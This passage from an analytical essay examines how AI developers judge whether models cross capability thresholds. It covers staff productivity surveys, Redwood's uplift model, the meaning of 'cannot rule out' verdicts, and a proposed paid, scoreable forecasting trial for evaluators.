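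Later verdicts relied on other kinds of evidence. In the contents list of the Claude Sonnet 4.6 system card, also from February 2026, the section explaining Anthropic's determination on AI research includes benchmark tests but no staff survey. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, argues by comparison, describing Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Any mistake in the earlier verdict carries over to the new one. The reasoning can also fail if the new model is weaker overall but stronger at the dangerous task.

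For a model called Claude Mythos Preview, the public argument concerned a survey of productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises Anthropic for reporting a roughly fourfold gain without explaining what it meant. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, distinguishes several possible meanings:

- how much faster everyone would have to work without AI for the company to be equally productive;
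- how many times more employees the company would need without AI;
- how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI;
- what share of the work AI systems do.

The two measures can differ greatly. For example, if an employee used AI for low-value tasks she would otherwise have skipped, her work last week might have taken four times as long without AI, even though the company's speed increased by much less than a factor of four. Redwood's rough guess for the first measure was 1.55, and it thought well-informed Anthropic employees would also say about 1.5.

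The meaning matters because one of Anthropic's thresholds concerns a doubling of the overall pace of AI progress. In Redwood's simple model, speeding up staff by a factor of X speeds up research by X^0.55, because experiments also need computing power. About two thirds of AI progress comes from research and the rest from larger training runs. If X is 4, overall progress is

⅔ × 4^0.55 + ⅓ ≈ 1.75

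times as fast as without AI. Redwood considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and these give results from about 1.3 to 2.1. The same survey answer could therefore fall on either side of the threshold.

Anthropic estimated that a doubling would require a roughly fortyfold uplift, about ten times what it observed. In Redwood's model, an uplift of about 5.3-fold would be enough. Redwood suggests that the survey may measure a general impression rather than a defined quantity, and that Anthropic should say so if it does.

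METR wants more respondents, while Redwood would prefer people who have thought carefully about the definitions, even if they don't represent the whole staff. Redwood's approach seems better if the principal wants the best forecast of a future event. A representative sample is more useful for learning how a typical employee's work has changed, which is closer to the purpose of an earlier Anthropic survey in which staff reported an average productivity gain of 50%.

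Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that, by August 2026, Anthropic said AI assistance made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. This is another answer to a threshold question, and it is consistent with a speed gain of either 20% or 90%. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the rating for automated research as "low", with noticeably less conviction than before. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

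### "Cannot rule out"

Some verdicts require a probability much lower than 50%. When Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, it had not determined whether the model had passed the capability threshold that requires ASL-3 safeguards. The company applied them anyway because it could not "clearly rule out" the risks.

This wording fits a question with three answers. If the principal chose thresholds of 1% and 90%, "ruled out" would mean a probability below 1%, "reached" would mean a probability above 90%, and "cannot rule out" would cover everything in between. Anthropic similarly uses two thresholds for scores on one set of virology tasks, where a score below 50% rules out a level of concern, a score above 80% indicates it, and a score in between calls for more evaluation. But a score of 50% does not mean that the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the level has been reached.

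The lower threshold can depend on how bad each of the two mistakes is, as in the umbrella example. If leaving a dangerous model unprotected would cause losses 100 times the cost of the safeguards, the threshold is 1%.

OpenAI used a similar verdict for cyber capabilities in 2026. Its Preparedness Framework has "High" and "Critical" levels. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, OpenAI treated that model as "High" in February as a precaution. On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical". OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra as its first "Critical" model.

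The August statement is compatible with believing that there was a 5% or a 60% chance that Astra was at the "Critical" level. It would have been just as correct if further tests had shown that Astra was not at that level, so the September verdict doesn't show how good the August judgement was. To interpret the statement, an outside reader would need to know how low the probability had to be before OpenAI would rule the level out.

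"Cannot rule out" is also a safe answer for an evaluator who has learned nothing. The principal can pay for "ruled out" instead, but the low threshold keeps the incentive small. With a 1% threshold and a boundary weight of $1,000, "ruled out" pays $10 if the capability is absent and loses $990 if it is present, while "cannot rule out" pays nothing. An evaluator whose careful work lowers her belief to 0.2% expects to gain only $8 by reporting "ruled out". The principal therefore has to pay for the work separately, for instance by requiring a written case that a reviewer can check.

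A principal also can't learn quickly whether evaluators are applying such a threshold well. Suppose a developer rules out a capability for a series of models and none of them turns out to have it. Even if the cases are independent, it takes 299 such cases to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

Anthropic used a low threshold for Sonnet 4.5's safeguards and a 50% threshold in the Opus 4.6 survey, although both were meant to rule something out. Anthropic's actions were more cautious than the survey. Because of the uncertainty, it prepared a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, one of the two things AI R&D-4 requires. The model already had the other, ASL-3 security. The verdict therefore made little difference to what the policy required, but the later claim of "very low" risk depended heavily on it.

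### Payment for accuracy

METR's review covers the survey's title, options, sample and follow-ups but doesn't mention any payment or score for accurate answers. Neither does the *Risk Report*'s description of the survey. A developer or institute could still be scoring its evaluators privately, but that would require an event that will settle the answer and someone to decide whether it happened, and neither document describes these.

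The Opus 4.6 question was whether the model *could be made* into a replacement within three months. If nobody seriously tried, the lack of a replacement at the deadline would prove little. METR observed that months of public use had brought no credible reports of automated research. This is useful evidence, but it does not establish what a determined team could have achieved.

### A version that could be scored

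A scoreable version of the survey question needs an attempt that takes place whatever the staff answer. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic could have assigned a team of fixed size to improve the model's scaffolding for 90 days after the survey. The model would then have attempted 20 week-long assignments from the company's real backlog, and entry-level researchers would have done the same assignments separately. Some assignments would need to have unclear goals or competing priorities, since staff said the model mainly struggled with these.

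An outside organisation would choose the assignments and appoint three reviewers before the survey. For each assignment, the reviewers would see the two results without knowing which came from the model, and vote for the better one. The model would pass if it won at least ten of the 20 comparisons. The reviewers would have to finish within 60 days of the end of the engineering work, so the question would resolve by day 150. They would receive a flat fee, because paying them to agree with each other would raise the same problems as peer scoring.

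The survey question would then be "What is the probability that Opus 4.6 passes this trial?" Staff would choose one of four tiers, separated by thresholds of 1%, 10% and 30%.

The first threshold has to be higher than the chance that a clearly worse model passes the trial by luck. Suppose a model is either as good as an entry-level researcher, and wins half the comparisons on average, or clearly worse, and wins a fifth of them. If the assignments are independent and the pass mark is ten wins, the equally good model passes 59% of the time and the worse model 0.26% of the time. If the pass mark is eight wins, they pass 87% and 3.2% of the time. Even someone certain that the model was worse would then give it a 3.2% chance of passing, so nobody could honestly choose "below 1%".

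The pass mark of ten also explains the 30% threshold. An employee who thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is as good as a researcher should give it about a 30% chance of passing. An employee who gives the model a 1% chance of passing, which is the threshold, thinks there is about a 1.3% chance that it is as good as a researcher. This is close to METR's suggested "very unlikely" option.

The payments could use boundary weights of $2,000, $500 and $100, plus a fixed $100 when the model fails so that nobody owes money.

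| Tier | Probability of passing | Model passes | Model fails | Expected at 0.5% | Expected at 5% | Expected at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Very unlikely" | below 1% | $0 | $100 | **$99.50** | $95 | $80 |
| "Unlikely" | 1% to 10% | $1,980 | $80 | $89.50 | **$175** | $460 |
| "Possible" | 10% to 30% | $2,430 | $30 | $42 | $150 | **$510** |
| "Likely" | above 30% | $2,500 | $0 | $12.50 | $125 | $500 |

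An employee who answered "unlikely" in the original survey, and would have given a 45% chance there, should give the model about a 27% chance of passing. Her expected payment is now highest if she answers "possible", and answering "very unlikely" would lower it by about $595. Payments to 16 respondents would total at most $1,600 if the model failed and $40,000 if it passed. The trial itself, which includes 20 person-weeks of comparison work by researchers, would cost far more.

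The incentive is weaker near the lowest threshold. An employee who believes the probability is 0.5% gains $10 by answering honestly, and one who believes it is 2% gains $20. These sums are small compared with any stake that staff have in their employer's success, and such a stake shifts the threshold at which they change their answers. The outside organisation should therefore collect the answers and keep individual answers from managers. Members of the engineering team should not be paid to respond, because they could affect the result.

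Anthropic would publish the number of answers in each tier. If six employees answered "very unlikely", five "unlikely", four "possible" and one "likely", the median belief would lie between 1% and 10%, so it would be false to claim that most staff consider a pass very unlikely. With a single threshold at 30%, Anthropic would have learned only that 15 of the 16 put the probability below 30%.

The company should state in advance which distribution of answers it would accept as ruling out the capability. It might require at least 12 answers of "very unlikely" and a written response to every "possible" or "likely". To check whether respondents understood the question, it can ask all of them to explain their answers before the survey closes.

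The trial would finish too late to inform the company's decision on whether to release the model. But the payment requires only that the company firmly commit to holding the trial, even when the verdict is "ruled out". If the company tested only the models that worried its staff, whether a verdict could be checked would depend on what the verdict was.

One pass or fail result per model is too little data to measure whether staff are well calibrated. The outside organisation could also ask staff for the probability that the model wins each of the 20 comparisons, and pay them according to the Brier score of one randomly chosen answer. This would produce 20 correlated outcomes per model and begin to address METR's doubt about how accurately staff make such judgements.

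A second question would have to cover METR's concern about rapid acceleration without full automation. The easiest of Redwood's meanings of uplift to test is how much longer the same work would take without AI. The company could randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI, and staff could predict whether the average time would be more than twice as long without it. Redwood prefers to measure how much faster staff would have to work without AI for the company to be equally productive, but this describes a choice nobody will face. An experiment could inform an estimate of it, but the principal would still need a model like Redwood's to turn the measured time savings into a verdict on the pace of AI progress.
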